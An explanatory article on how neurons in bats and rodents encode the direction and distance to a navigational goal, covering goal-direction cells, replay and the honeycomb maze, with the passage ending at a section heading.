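# How bats and rodents code the direction and distance to a goal, and what this suggests about goals in trained agents

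## What must an animal know to head for a place it cannot see?

Goal-directed navigation is travel toward a particular place, often one that the traveller cannot see, hear or smell from its starting point. In both bats and rodents, researchers have found neurons whose firing changes with the direction or distance of the place the animal is heading for. An observer normally has to infer an animal's goal from its behaviour, but here the goal seems to leave a measurable trace in the brain before the animal arrives. Researchers also ask whether artificial networks trained to navigate contain anything that corresponds to the destination.

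According to *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, 2026), the basic problem is that an animal trying to reach place B, and not place C, must access information about B while still at place A. The best-known spatial neurons in the brain do not obviously supply this information.

### Cells for place and for heading

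Most of the recordings come from the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each half of the mammalian brain. People with damage there have trouble finding their way and, more generally, remembering. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, described 76 units (electrical signals that they took to come from single neurons) in 23 rats on a small platform. Eight of these units fired only, or fired most, when the rat was in a certain part of the platform and facing a certain way. For one of the eight, a hand also had to be pressing lightly on the rat's back. They argued that the hippocampus provides a map, though the evidence was thin and they called it preliminary in the subtitle. Without the map, they claimed, a rat could not reach a chosen place from an arbitrary start and would have to rely on rules such as turning left at the junction or following a smell.

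These neurons are now called place cells, and the region where a place cell fires is its place field. A place cell's firing can also depend on which way the animal faces, strongly so in some tasks, though textbooks usually leave this out.

Head-direction cells signal which way an animal's head is pointing. Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats*, found them in an area next to the hippocampus, where they made up about 26% of the recorded cells. Each cell fired when the rat's head pointed within a range, usually about 90 degrees wide, around that cell's preferred direction, and hardly at all otherwise. The rat's location had almost no effect on the firing.

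Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. Each grid cell has many firing fields. *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues, 2005) showed that these fields sit at the corners of equilateral triangles that tile the floor. The spacing varies from cell to cell, from around 25 cm to over 3 m in the largest on record, according to *Using Grid Cells for Navigation* (Bush, Barry and colleagues, 2015). Because the pattern is regular, grid cells could serve as a measure of distance, unlike place cells, whose fields are scattered without evident order.

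The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014), which announced the prize for the discovery of place and grid cells, called the system an "inner GPS". The comparison is apt because the system, like a satellite receiver, gives the user's position, but the destination has to be supplied separately.

In *Remembering goal locations*, Poucet and Hok (2017) concluded that place cells probably do not encode the goal directly. An animal may need to think about its goal anywhere along the way. If the place cell for the goal fired each time, it would fire all over the room and no longer indicate where the animal is. Place fields are in fact fairly tight, even while rats are navigating. Poucet and Hok allowed that the goal might still be encoded indirectly, such as by a small shift of place fields toward it, or by a separate set of cells elsewhere that receives input from place cells.

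### Two frames of reference

An egocentric description gives a goal's location relative to the animal's body (ahead, behind, to the left), while an allocentric description gives it relative to the surroundings (north, near the east wall). Head-direction cells are allocentric because their firing depends on where the head points in the room, not on its angle to the trunk. The review *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* describes the usual test for whether cells are anchored to the surroundings, which is to rotate the distant landmarks. The preferred directions of head-direction cells rotate with the landmarks, and so do place fields.

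Rats can solve the same problem in either frame. Gobbo and colleagues hid food in one of six sand-filled wells in a square arena, let rats find it, and tested their memory 90 minutes later. Some rats started from different sides of the arena on different trials, so they could rely only on the well's position in the room. The others started every trial of a session from the same box and could learn a direction relative to their own body at the start. Both groups became very accurate. When the experimenters then drew curtains around the arena, the rats with varied starts dropped to chance, while those with a fixed start did as well as before. The fixed-start rats also coped when the experimenters rotated the start and the goal together by 180 degrees, which changes every allocentric relation but not the egocentric ones.

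A direction that a rat learns once, at the door of the start box, is still a rather primitive piece of egocentric knowledge. An animal that wanders, or that someone pushes off course, needs a direction that stays correct as it moves. This is where the goal vector comes in: the direction and distance from the animal to the goal, at each moment. In the allocentric frame, the direction part is the goal direction, the compass direction of the line from animal to goal. In the egocentric frame it is the goal bearing, the angle between that line and the animal's heading. The distance is the same in both frames. A single subtraction connects them:

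goal bearing = goal direction − heading

Heading is the direction in which the animal faces or moves. These directions can differ, and experimenters use whichever they can measure. In *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats*, Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues (2017) used the direction of flight because their cameras were too far away to resolve separate lights on a bat's head. They also call the egocentric angle the "goal-direction angle", which has caused some confusion because it is the goal bearing in the terms used here.

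Suppose an animal is at (1, 1), in metres east and north of a corner of the room, and its goal is at (4, 5). The goal is 3 m east and 4 m north of the animal, so by Pythagoras it is 5 m away, in a direction 53 degrees counterclockwise from east. If the animal's heading is 20 degrees counterclockwise from east, the goal bearing is 53 − 20 = 33 degrees to the left. In the animal's own coordinates, the goal is about 4.2 m ahead and 2.7 m to the left. The table shows how these quantities change when the animal moves, each time from the same starting position.

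| What the animal does | Heading | Goal distance | Goal direction | Goal bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at the start | 20° | 5.0 m | 53° | 33° left |
| Turns on the spot, 60° to the left | 80° | 5.0 m | 53° | 27° right |
| Walks 2 m without turning | 20° | 3.5 m | 71° | 51° left |
| Turns to face the goal, then walks 2 m | 53° | 3.0 m | 53° | 0° |

Turning on the spot changes only the bearing. Walking, even without turning, changes the distance and usually the goal direction too, unless the animal moves straight along the line to the goal. So a brain that stored the goal vector in allocentric form would not need to update it when the head turned, but would have to update it with nearly every step. An egocentric vector would need updating in both cases, but it has the advantage of being in the form needed for movement, because an animal steers left or right, not north or south. *The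 Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 review, gives the example of a person at a known street corner, who has to convert a place and orientation on the map into the action "turn left".

Angles wrap around at 360 degrees, so subtracting the heading from the goal direction can give a misleading result. If the goal direction is 10 degrees and the heading is 350, subtraction gives −340, but the goal is 20 degrees to the left. Sarel and colleagues correct for this by converting every difference to the equivalent angle between −180 and 180 degrees.

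The geometry also shows how a neuron tuned to goal bearing would differ from a head-direction cell. At each spot in their chamber, Taube and colleagues drew an arrow in the direction the rat faced when the cell fired most. For any one cell, the arrows were parallel. For a neuron that prefers a goal bearing of zero, the arrows would all point at the goal, and for one that prefers 90 degrees, they would circle it.

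### Measuring how a neuron is tuned

To find out whether a neuron is tuned to the goal bearing, researchers compute its tuning curve, which is its average firing rate at each bearing. Sarel and colleagues divided the full circle into 18 bins of 20 degrees. For each bin, they counted the spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons emit) that occurred while the bat was flying at a bearing in that range, and divided by the total time it flew at those bearings. Without this division, the curve would peak at the bearings where the bat flew most. They discarded bins with less than 1.5 seconds of flight because the rates were too unreliable.

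A tuning curve with one broad hump and a curve that is nearly flat look different to the eye, but one needs a number to compare hundreds of cells. The usual choice is the mean resultant length, R. Picture each bin as an arrow that points in the direction of the bin, θ, and is as long as the firing rate there, r. Lay the arrows tip to tail. R is the straight-line distance from the start of the chain to its end, divided by the summed length of all the arrows:

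R = √[(Σ r cos θ)² + (Σ r sin θ)²] / Σ r

For example, with only four bins, a neuron might fire at 6 spikes per second when the goal is ahead (0 degrees), 2 when it is to the left (90), 1 when it is behind (180) and 1 when it is to the right (270). The cosine terms add up to 6 − 1 = 5, the sine terms to 2 − 1 = 1, and the rates to 10. R is therefore √26 / 10, or about 0.51, and the combined arrow points about 11 degrees to the left of straight ahead. R would be 0 if the rates were equal in all four bins, and 1 if the neuron fired in only one bin.

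Sarel and colleagues call this number the directionality index or Rayleigh vector length. They multiply it by a small correction for bin width, which raises it by half a percent with 18 bins. As one of several criteria for counting a neuron as tuned, they required a value above 0.25. A neuron whose rate varies as a cosine around the circle reaches that value when its highest rate is three times its lowest, so this criterion alone is not very strict. The measure can also miss neurons that are sensitive to the bearing. For example, a neuron that fires at 5 spikes per second with the goal ahead, 5 with the goal behind and none with the goal at either side has an R of zero, because the arrows cancel.

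### Two proposals for coding a goal

The idea that brains compute vectors to goals came from studying behaviour, much of it in insects. *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis* (Müller and Wehner, 1988) describes how desert ants search for food along winding routes and then go home in a straight line. They do this by path integration, keeping a running total of the distance and direction travelled since leaving the nest. The experiments suggested that the ants do not compute the exact vector sum that a human navigator would. The running total becomes less reliable on longer trips. According to *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, ants that have foraged farther away search over a wider area when they fail to find the nest.

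To go home, an ant needs only the running total. To return to a food site, it must also recall what the total was at the food and compare that with the total now. Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999), in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, report that desert ants can do this, as honeybees and hamsters can. They describe the comparison as essentially vector subtraction, the same operation that gave 3 m east and 4 m north in the example above. Insects have no hippocampus, so the ant results show only that some nervous systems can do this.

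For rodents the standard demonstration is the water maze, a round pool in which a rat or mouse has to find a platform hidden below the surface. Scholarpedia's *Morris water maze* notes that nothing near the platform marks its position, so the animal normally has to rely on spatial memory. *Place navigation impaired in rats with hippocampal lesions* (Morris, Garrud and colleagues, 1982) found that rats with damage to the hippocampus do badly at the task. A rat that swims directly to the platform from an unfamiliar starting point is not following a beacon or a fixed series of turns, but it may not have computed a vector either. Bush and colleagues point to a simpler method, in which the animal compares the place cells active now with those that were active at the goal and moves so as to make the two patterns more alike.

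That simpler method has a limited range. Once the animal is farther from the goal than the width of the largest place field (about 10 m in the recordings that Bush and colleagues cite), the two patterns have nothing in common, and no small movement makes them more alike. Learning over many trials can extend the range, but it biases the animal toward familiar routes. Theorists have therefore looked for better methods, and their proposals fall into two families.

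In one family of models, the goal is the end of a sequence. Place cells for the locations between the animal and the goal fire one after another while the animal is still at the start, and the animal then follows that path. Poucet and Hok describe models in which a signal spreads backward from the goal to the animal's current position and picks out the places along the shortest route. A sequence can bend around a wall, but it can only run through places for which the animal already has place cells, so it doesn't easily explain shortcuts across ground the animal has never visited.

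In the other family of schemes, the brain computes an explicit goal vector. This makes new shortcuts easy, since the animal doesn't need to have walked the direct line to the goal before. Obstacles are harder, because the straight line may lead into a wall. The brain also needs a circuit that can subtract the animal's position from the goal's, and Bush and colleagues have proposed several built on grid cells. Poucet and Hok add that any such circuit needs a strong signal to mark which point in the grid code is the goal, and in 2017 it was unclear where that signal would come from. The two schemes are compatible, and Poucet and Hok cite evidence that humans use both in parallel.

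The two accounts predict different patterns in neural recordings. If the brain represents the goal as the end of a sequence, no single neuron has to be tuned to it, and the evidence would be in the order in which place cells fire, probably within a fraction of a second. If the brain holds an explicit vector, some neurons should be tuned to goal bearing or goal direction, with their peak firing at the same angle wherever the animal is. When an experimenter moves the goal, their tuning should shift to the new location. Theorists had argued for such neurons since the 1990s, but nobody had found one when Sarel and colleagues began recording from flying bats.

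## What did recordings from flying bats show?

Sarel and colleagues trained three Egyptian fruit bats to fly in a room measuring 5.8 by 4.6 m, with a ceiling at 2.7 m. The only place to land was the goal, a raised platform or ball near the middle of the room, where the bats could rest and eat banana. The bats chose when to land and flew long, winding routes first. An average flight lasted 7.7 seconds and covered 16.4 m, although the corners of the room are only about 3.7 m from its centre.

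The bats' detours took them through all bearings to the goal, so the experimenters could compare one bearing with another. If the bats had always flown directly to the platform, the goal would have been straight ahead on every flight. Because the goal was in the middle, the bats could also face it from any side, so the same bearing occurred at many different positions and headings.

Fine wires in the bats' brains picked up the spikes, and a small device on the head stored them, so the bats could fly without a cable. All 309 neurons were in CA1, the part of the hippocampus where most recordings in this field are made.

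### Cells tuned to the goal bearing

Of the 309 neurons, 58 (19%) were tuned to the goal bearing, and Sarel and colleagues named these goal-direction cells. The share was roughly similar in the three bats, at 18, 22 and 14%. To count as a goal-direction cell, a neuron needed a high enough mean resultant length and had to meet further criteria. For example, its tuning had to be similar in the odd and even minutes of a session, and had to explain its firing better than the bat's position did.

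The cells' preferred bearings covered the full circle, with straight ahead overrepresented. A cell that prefers 90 degrees to the left, for example, fires most when the bat is flying past the goal with the goal on its left. Scientific American wrongly reported that the 58 cells fired only when the bats were flying directly toward the landing site. If all the cells preferred straight ahead, a drop in their firing would show that the bat was off course, but not which way to steer back. Sarel and colleagues argue that with cells for every bearing, a bat can work out its deviation from the goal even during a detour.

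Of the 58 cells, 32 were also tuned to place, and their place fields almost vanished when the bat flew with the goal on the side opposite to the preferred bearing. The other 26 had no significant place tuning, and 18 of those, about 6% of all the neurons recorded, were not tuned to head direction either. Place cells were much more common. There were 101 by the usual criteria, and 69 of them were not tuned to the goal bearing.

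The tuning was present well before landing, which suggests that the cells did not respond only to the final approach. Sarel and colleagues also divided the floor plan into 20 cm squares and recalculated the tuning as if each square in turn were the goal. On average, the tuning was sharpest for the real goal.

Some neurons may have been counted more than once because they were recorded on several days. When the team kept only one day of recording from each bundle of wires, 16 goal-direction cells remained, and the main results were similar.

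### A goal behind a curtain

When the platform was in plain view, a cell tuned to the goal's direction might have been responding to the sight of the platform. For two of the bats, each day began with the goal behind an opaque curtain that was 3 m long and as high as the ceiling. The curtain blocked vision, smell and echolocation (locating objects by the echoes of one's own calls), and a bat had to fly around one end of it to reach the goal. The goal's position behind the curtain changed daily, so the bats had to learn it again each time.

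Sarel and colleagues recorded 158 neurons in this experiment and analysed only the moments when the bat could not see the goal. They found 43 neurons (27%) tuned to the bearing of the hidden goal, with 30% of neurons in one bat and 9% in the other. This time there was no excess of cells tuned to a goal straight ahead. The researchers suggest that a bat that has to detour needs all bearings equally.

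The bats could still see the curtain and might have used its edges as landmarks. The tuning was sharper for the hidden goal than for the far edge of the curtain, though the statistical evidence for this difference is not very strong. There is stronger evidence from when the goal was no longer there. The tuning to the curtain's edge became much weaker, even though the curtain stayed in place and the bats kept flying behind it. The tuning was also similar whether the bat eventually went around the left or the right end. So the cells seem to depend on where the bat remembers the goal to be, not on a visible landmark or the route.

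For the second session, the experimenters moved the goal to the middle of the room while the bat kept flying and the recording continued. They calculated each neuron's tuning to the now-empty spot behind the curtain. Of the 43 neurons tuned to the hidden goal, 27 had lost that tuning. Likewise, of the 31 neurons tuned to the central goal, 21 had no tuning to that spot when the goal was behind the curtain. Some neurons were also recorded in a third session, with the goal back behind the curtain. Those tuned to the hidden goal in the first session were tuned to it again, so slow drift in the recordings is unlikely to explain the changes.

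Sarel and colleagues report that 60 of 74 goal-direction cells, or 81%, were tuned to only one of the two goals. They apparently reached 74 by adding the 43 cells tuned to one goal to the 31 tuned to the other, which double-counts the seven cells tuned to both. Counting each cell once would give 60 of 67, or 90%.

The other 16 of the 43 cells stayed tuned to the goal's old location. Some may have been slow to change. Although some cells switched abruptly when the goal moved, in a few the tuning faded over 10 to 15 minutes, which the researchers think might be a memory trace of the old goal. Some of the 16 may instead have been tuned to something else near the curtain all along.

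### Distance to the goal

A bat's distance from its goal can mean the path distance, which is the length of the flight left before landing, or the straight-line distance, which is the length of the goal vector. The two can be very different on a winding flight. A bat 2 m from the platform may still have 12 m to fly because it is about to circle the room again.

The firing of 49 neurons (16%) depended on path distance. A little over half of these goal-distance cells fired most within the last 2 m before landing. The others peaked earlier, some as much as 10 m before landing. Sarel and colleagues found that tuning was generally sharper for path distance than for straight-line distance, with some exceptions. Distance and time are hard to separate in an animal that flies at a fairly steady speed. Tuning was slightly sharper for path distance than for the time left until landing, but the difference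 was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

The criteria for goal-distance cells were looser than those for goal-direction cells. A neuron needed a peak less than 3 m wide, more than 50 spikes, and spikes on more than 15 passes through the peak. Unlike a goal-direction cell, it did not have to pass a test of whether its peak could arise by chance. The 16% figure for distance is therefore less secure than the 19% for direction.

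A fourth bat provided the most direct evidence that these cells track the distance to the goal rather than the bat's position in the room. This bat could land on either of two identical platforms at opposite ends of the room. Five of its 34 recorded neurons were tuned to distance, and the researchers show two of them in detail. Both fired most when the bat was a short flight from the platform where it was about to land, so the place in the room where they fired most depended on which platform the bat was flying to.

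Reward is another possible explanation for the cells that fire near the goal. Landing brings food and rest, so a neuron that fires in the last 2 m could be signalling an imminent reward. Sarel and colleagues did not try to separate reward from distance by varying the size of the reward, because landing is itself rewarding for a flying bat and nobody knows how to measure that part of the reward. But they argue that expectation of reward cannot explain the cells that fire far from the goal, since a neuron that peaks 8 m before landing has already passed its peak by the time the reward is close.

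This is a reasonable argument against one alternative, but there are others. Path distance depends on what the bat is going to do, and these bats were free to decide. A neuron can track path distance from 8 m away only if the rest of the flight is already more or less settled, or at least predictable from the bat's habits. Such a neuron might mark the moment when the bat commits to landing, and its relation to distance would then be incidental.

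### What "vectorial" means here

Sarel and colleagues found neurons tuned to the goal's bearing, its distance or both, and they call this a vectorial representation. A neuron tuned to both might fire most when the goal is 30 degrees to the left and 3 m away, and less when either value changes. Among the goal-distance cells, those with sharper distance tuning also tended to have sharper bearing tuning, with a correlation of 0.65.

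However, most of these neurons are tuned to path distance, and a bearing and a path distance do not make a geometric vector because they do not pick out a point. If the goal is 30 degrees to the left and the bat still has 8 m to fly, the goal could be 1 m away or 3 m away. Sarel and colleagues reply that bats travelling long distances in the wild fly in very straight lines, so path distance and straight-line distance are nearly the same. They add that some of the recorded neurons followed straight-line distance, often in combination with bearing, and they regard these as a full vectorial representation. They show two examples of this combined tuning. Only tuning of this kind matches the geometric definition, and there is much less evidence for it than for tuning to bearing.

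The analysis treated the vector as two-dimensional. It left out the vertical direction because the bats mostly stayed near the height of the goal, although a flying animal needs that direction too. The cells also only partly fit the idea of an explicit goal vector. In the simplest version of that idea, a cell's tuning would shift to the new location when the goal moved. Most of the cells were instead tuned to one goal and not the other, so a largely different set of cells represented the goal in its new place. The evidence is all correlational, and the experiment does not show how the brain computes the vector or whether the bat uses it to steer.

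### Firing that runs ahead of the bat

In 2021 Nicholas Dotson and Michael Yartsev asked whether place cells in bats signal the animal's present position. Bats suit this question because they can fly metres in the time a rat takes to move a few centimetres, which makes it much easier to tell whether a neuron's firing matches the animal's present position or the position it will reach slightly later. A news release from the University of California, Berkeley, *A peek inside a flying bat's brain uncovers clues to mammalian navigation* (2021), describes two experiments. In one, people encouraged the bats to explore the whole volume of a room. In the other, automatic feeders at several locations enticed them to fly around.

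Dotson and Yartsev then compared the neurons' firing at each moment with the bat's earlier and later positions. Some neurons appeared to carry no spatial information when their firing was compared with the bat's present position, but their firing closely matched its position up to a second later. Other neurons matched past positions. Together, the cells seemed to represent a stretch of the flight path rather than a single point.

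This non-local coding may not be coding of a goal, because the position one second ahead is on the bat's path whether or not the path leads to a goal, and the effect also occurred during undirected exploration. It offers another explanation for some of the cells found in 2017. The bats in that experiment flew at 2.6 m per second on average, so a place cell that had its field at the platform but fired one second early would fire about 2.6 m before landing. The platform is usually ahead of the bat at that point, so the cell might look tuned to short distances and to a bearing of zero. This can't explain cells that are tuned to other bearings or peak 8 m from landing, and it can't easily explain tuning that is present early in the flight.

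Forli, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats*, recorded between 49 and 322 neurons at a time from bats that foraged freely for fruit. They used a statistical model, called a decoder, to estimate the bat's position from the neurons' combined activity. During flight, the decoded position repeatedly moved ahead of the bat and came back. These sweeps were synchronized with the wing-beat, at about eight per second. Similar sweeps in rats accompany theta, a hippocampal rhythm that was undetectable in most of the bats' flights. The sweeps were less frequent during turns, when the bats also echolocated more, and the researchers suggest that active sensing briefly interrupts them.

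When the bats were resting, their place cells sometimes fired in the same order as during an earlier flight, but compressed into about a third of a second. This is called replay, and it could be a way of planning a route to a goal. If bats used replay to plan the next flight, we would expect it to occur shortly before take-off, at the place where that flight begins. But only 11% of the replays that ran forward were close to take-off in both time and place. Forli and colleagues also found that replay did not simply repeat the most recent, frequent or rewarded flights. The bats could have been planning further ahead, but these results give no evidence that replay represents the next goal in particular.

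### Longer distances and occupied goals

Forli and colleagues note that the species may commute dozens of kilometres to feed, so a room 6 m long is very small for it. Eliav (2021), in *Multiscale representation of very large environments in the hippocampus of flying bats*, reported that individual neurons recorded in a 200 m tunnel had several place fields of very different sizes, the smallest about 0.6 m. Eliav, Maimon and colleagues (2025) found that replay after flights in such a tunnel covered only short fragments of the journey, including landings and encounters with other bats.

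Tuning to the goal bearing is hard to measure in a tunnel, because a bat flying toward the far end nearly always has its goal straight ahead. But tunnels would be useful for testing whether a goal-distance cell that fires most 8 m before landing in a room still does so at the end of a 200 m flight, or whether its preferred distance increases with the length of the flight.

Tuning to distance does not require a goal either. *Natural switches in behaviour rapidly modulate hippocampal coding* reports that CA1 neurons switched from representing a bat's position alone to jointly representing its position and its distance to another bat in the tunnel, which it had to avoid rather than reach. The goal-distance cells reported in 2017 may therefore belong to a more general system that tracks the distance to whatever the bat has to deal with at the moment.

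Firing also depends on who is at the landing spot. *Hippocampal representation during collective spatial behaviour in bats* reports on 254 neurons recorded in groups of six or seven bats. Most of the neurons carried information about the bat's own position, and they fired most commonly around take-off or landing spots. According to Neuroscience News' *Bats Navigate Social Life with Brain's GPS*, their firing during an approach also reflected whether another bat was at the landing spot, and which bat it was. Snyder, Qi and Yartsev (2024), in *Neural representation of human experimenters in the bat hippocampus*, found that many neurons in flying bats changed their activity depending on which person was at the landing target. A difference in firing between two goals could therefore reflect who is at each goal rather than where the goals are.

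Quanta Magazine's *How Animals Build a Sense of Direction* (2026) describes a team that made neural recordings from six bats as they flew over a seven-acre island off the coast of Tanzania. The study was about the bats' sense of direction, not goals, but it shows that neural recording is practical during free flight outdoors.

### Questions still open

The 2017 experiment did not establish how goal-direction cells behave when an animal has a choice of goals. The fourth bat had two platforms, but Sarel and colleagues left it out of the main direction analysis because both goals were present at once. If a cell tracked the direction of whichever platform the bat was about to choose, it would be signalling something like an intention. Memory of a landing place would be enough to explain a cell that kept to one platform regardless of the bat's choice. The later bat studies described above do not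 answer this question or separate the effects of reward from those of distance in the original goal cells.

It is also unclear where the bearing signal comes from and whether bats need it to reach a hidden goal. Sarel and colleagues speculated that losing such cells might explain why rats with hippocampal damage do badly in the water maze, but they did not switch off any cells to test this. A grant abstract, *The Emergence Persistence and Plasticity of Neural Codes for Self-Selected Goal-Directed Navigation*, mentions preliminary evidence that separate sets of neurons are active while bats plan, carry out and evaluate a flight to a goal. The project's methods include wireless optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. Researchers could use it to silence neurons in a flying bat and see whether the bat still finds the platform behind the curtain.

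## How do place cells in rats and mice respond to the direction of a goal?

The bat study led other researchers to look for similar tuning in rodents. In *Heading direction with respect to a reference point modulates place-cell activity*, Jercog, Ahmadian and colleagues (2019) looked for tuning to a point in space in mice that had no particular goal. They recorded 1,244 CA1 neurons in 12 mice foraging in a box 50 cm square, and analysed the 697 that met their minimum criteria for firing and for coverage of the box. Food was scattered all over the floor, and there was also a small pellet near one corner. They defined heading as the direction of movement, as in the bat study.

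To separate heading from place, they divided the box into 100 squares and the circle of headings into 10 ranges. In each square, they divided a neuron's firing rate at each heading by its average rate in that square. A value of 1.5 therefore means that the neuron fires 50% more than it usually does at that spot. They then fitted a simple formula to these values:

relative firing rate = α + g cos(θ − θₚ)

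Here θ is the bearing of a fixed point in the room, called the reference point, θₚ is the bearing at which the neuron's rate peaks, and g is the strength of the effect. α only keeps the average at 1. With g at 0.5 and θₚ at zero, for example, a neuron fires at about 1.5 times its usual rate when the mouse heads toward the point and at half its usual rate when the mouse heads away. The fitting procedure finds the reference point coordinates that best match each neuron's firing.

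Of the 697 neurons, 56% were significantly tuned to heading relative to their reference point. About 64% of the reference points were inside the box and 7% were just outside it. The other 29% were so far away that tuning to them is effectively ordinary head-direction tuning, and many of these lay in the direction of the room's exit door. Nothing visible distinguished the points inside the box, and the position of a neuron's reference point was unrelated to that of its place field. For 38% of the neurons, g was negative, which generally meant that the neuron fired least when the mouse headed toward the point.

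Adding the reference point to a description based on place alone modestly increased the explained variation in firing, by an average of 12%. Because the point is chosen to fit the data, the analysis may also find one where none exists. Carpenter, Blackstad and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Egocentric Tuning in Hippocampal CA1 Neurons*, compared recordings from foraging rats with simulated data. The abstract of their preprint, *Investigating egocentric tuning in hippocampal CA1 neurons using simulated data* (2023), reports that established procedures produced many false positives. The 56% may therefore be too high. Because the task had no goal, the mouse data also could not show whether the points are related to goals.

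### The honeycomb maze

A rat that knows where the food is tends to run straight to it, so it rarely heads in other directions relative to the goal, whereas the bats did so on their winding flights. The water maze has the same problem, and a swimming rat also has unlimited choices at every point, each influenced by the one before. *The honeycomb maze provides a novel test to study hippocampal-dependent spatial navigation* (Wood, Bauza et al., 2018) describes a maze that breaks the journey into separate choices between two options. The maze has 37 hexagonal platforms that can rise and sink independently.

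In *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, Ormond and O’Keefe (2022) recorded from five rats on a larger version, about 2 m across, with 61 platforms. A trial begins with the rat alone on one raised platform. Two of the neighbouring platforms rise, and the rat steps onto one of them. Once it has stayed there for 5 seconds, the other two platforms sink. After another 4 to 10 seconds a new pair rises, and this repeats until the rat reaches the goal platform, which looks like all the others. The experimenter puts down a bowl of honey-flavoured corn flakes only after the rat gets there. To stop the rats from following scent trails, the experimenters wiped the maze with alcohol and rotated it by 30 degrees every four trials.

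At least one platform of each pair is closer to the goal than the rat is, but often neither lies in the goal's direction, so the rat has to work out which detour is better. Wood and colleagues found that rats can do this. In their version, rats chose correctly 86% of the time when the better platform was less than 30 degrees off the goal direction. When it was 90 degrees or more off, so that both platforms led away from the goal, they chose correctly 61% of the time, which is still better than chance. Wood and colleagues also report that rats with hippocampal damage learned the task poorly.

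While a rat waits on a small platform between choices, it turns and looks around, often through a full circle, so its neurons can be recorded at every heading on every platform it visits. Heading here means the direction of the head, because a rat turning on the spot has no direction of travel. Ormond and O'Keefe tracked the head with two infrared lights on the implant. In the session they analysed, the rats did not face the goal more than other directions.

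### How to find a convergence sink

For each place cell, Ormond and O'Keefe tested whether the cell's firing was strongly directional relative to any point in or around the maze, without assuming that this point would be the goal. They call such a point a convergence sink, or ConSink, because if you draw an arrow in each part of the maze showing the rat's average head direction when the cell fires there, the arrows tend to converge on that point.

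The search has the following steps:

1. Cover the camera's field of view with a grid of 34 × 29 candidate points, about 7 cm apart. Some of the 986 points are off the maze.
2. Take one candidate point. For every spike the cell fired, calculate the angle between the rat's head direction and the line from the rat to that point.
3. Sort these angles into 24 bins of 15 degrees, and correct for how long the rat spent at each angle on the platforms where the cell fired.
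4. Calculate the mean resultant length of the corrected distribution.
5. Repeat for all the other candidates, and keep the point with the highest value.

Suppose a cell fires at three spots on the maze, when the rat faces northeast at the western spot, northwest at the eastern spot, and north at a spot in between. If the three lines of sight meet at one point, the bearing of that point is zero at every spot and the mean resultant length is 1. For a candidate very far to the north, the bearings are 45 degrees to the left, 45 degrees to the right and zero, and the mean resultant length is about 0.80, so the search selects the meeting point. The distant candidate gives the same result as ordinary tuning to north, so the difference between 1 and 0.80 is also the evidence that this cell is not simply a head-direction cell. Real cells are much noisier, and one of the clear examples in the paper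 has a value of 0.63.

A search through 986 points will always find some point that looks good by chance. Ormond and O'Keefe therefore repeated the search 1,000 times for each cell, each time shuffling the head directions so that they no longer matched the rat's positions. A cell counted only if its real maximum was higher than 95% of the shuffled maxima. It also had to pass a test in which they shifted its spikes in time by at least a minute, which keeps the rhythm of its firing but breaks the link to what the rat was doing.

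### Where the sinks were

Of 456 place cells, 142 (31%) passed the tuning test, with shares between 24 and 39% in the five rats. If none of the cells were tuned, about 23 would pass at a 5% threshold. The researchers also repeated the search using only bursts of spikes, which gave cells a second chance to pass, but even twice as many false positives, about 46, would be far fewer than 142.

The sinks were widely scattered, and 45 of the 142 were off the maze, but they were densest around the goal in four of the five rats. To check that the maze's shape did not cause this, Ormond and O'Keefe compared the goal with its mirror image on the other side of the maze, and found that the sinks were closer to the real goal. The sinks also moved closer to the goal between the first and second halves of the session, although the rats already knew the task.

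Many cells fired most when their sink was to the side of the rat or behind it, but on average the preferred direction was within about 6 degrees of straight ahead. For each platform, the researchers gave every ConSink cell an arrow pointing in the rat's average head direction when that cell fired. The arrows were longer for cells that fired more and were more sharply tuned. When the researchers added up the arrows on each platform, the sums converged close to the goal in each rat. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Honeycomb maze reveals role of hippocampus in navigation decisions* (2022), a statement from the researchers' own institute, stresses that only the population points to the goal. A single cell points to its own sink, which may be a metre from the food.

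Every one of the 142 cells was more sharply tuned to its sink than to an allocentric direction. This comparison favours the sink, because each sink was the best of 986 candidates, while allocentric tuning involved no such search. To account for this, Ormond and O'Keefe simulated cells tuned only to allocentric direction, with various amounts of noise. The two measures were nearly equal in the simulated cells except at very high noise levels, so the search alone cannot explain the gap in the real cells. The averages also changed little when cells with sinks off the maze, where the two kinds of tuning are hardest to tell apart, were left out.

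The researchers used nested statistical models, which test whether adding a variable improves the prediction of a cell's spikes, to find out what else the cells encode. They tested the sink's bearing, its distance and its allocentric direction from the rat. Of the 142 cells, 81 (57%) encoded distance and at least one of the two kinds of direction, which is enough to locate the sink. The researchers argue that the population therefore has the information needed to calculate a vector to the goal from anywhere on the maze.

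I would be wrong to read this as 81 cells that each measure the distance to a sink.

 

A place cell fires in one region of the maze, and that region lies at some distance and in some allocentric direction from any fixed point. Part of the tuning the models detect may therefore be ordinary place tuning, measured relative to the sink instead of a corner of the room.

### Goal cells in bats, sink cells in rats

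The 31% in rats is not comparable with the 19% of goal-direction cells in bats, because Sarel and colleagues tested each bat neuron against the true goal, whereas Ormond and O'Keefe tested each rat neuron against its own best-fitting point. A rat cell with a sink far from the food counts toward the 31% but might not have counted as a goal-direction cell under the bat test.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, reanalysed the recordings from the same five rats and found that about 23% of all recorded neurons were tuned to the bearing of the goal itself. This is closer to the 19% that Sarel and colleagues found in bats, but the two studies used different statistical methods, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

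The bat neurons may also have had individual sinks. Their tuning was sharpest at the real goal only on average, and cells with sinks scattered around the platform could produce the same average.

### Moving the goal and removing it

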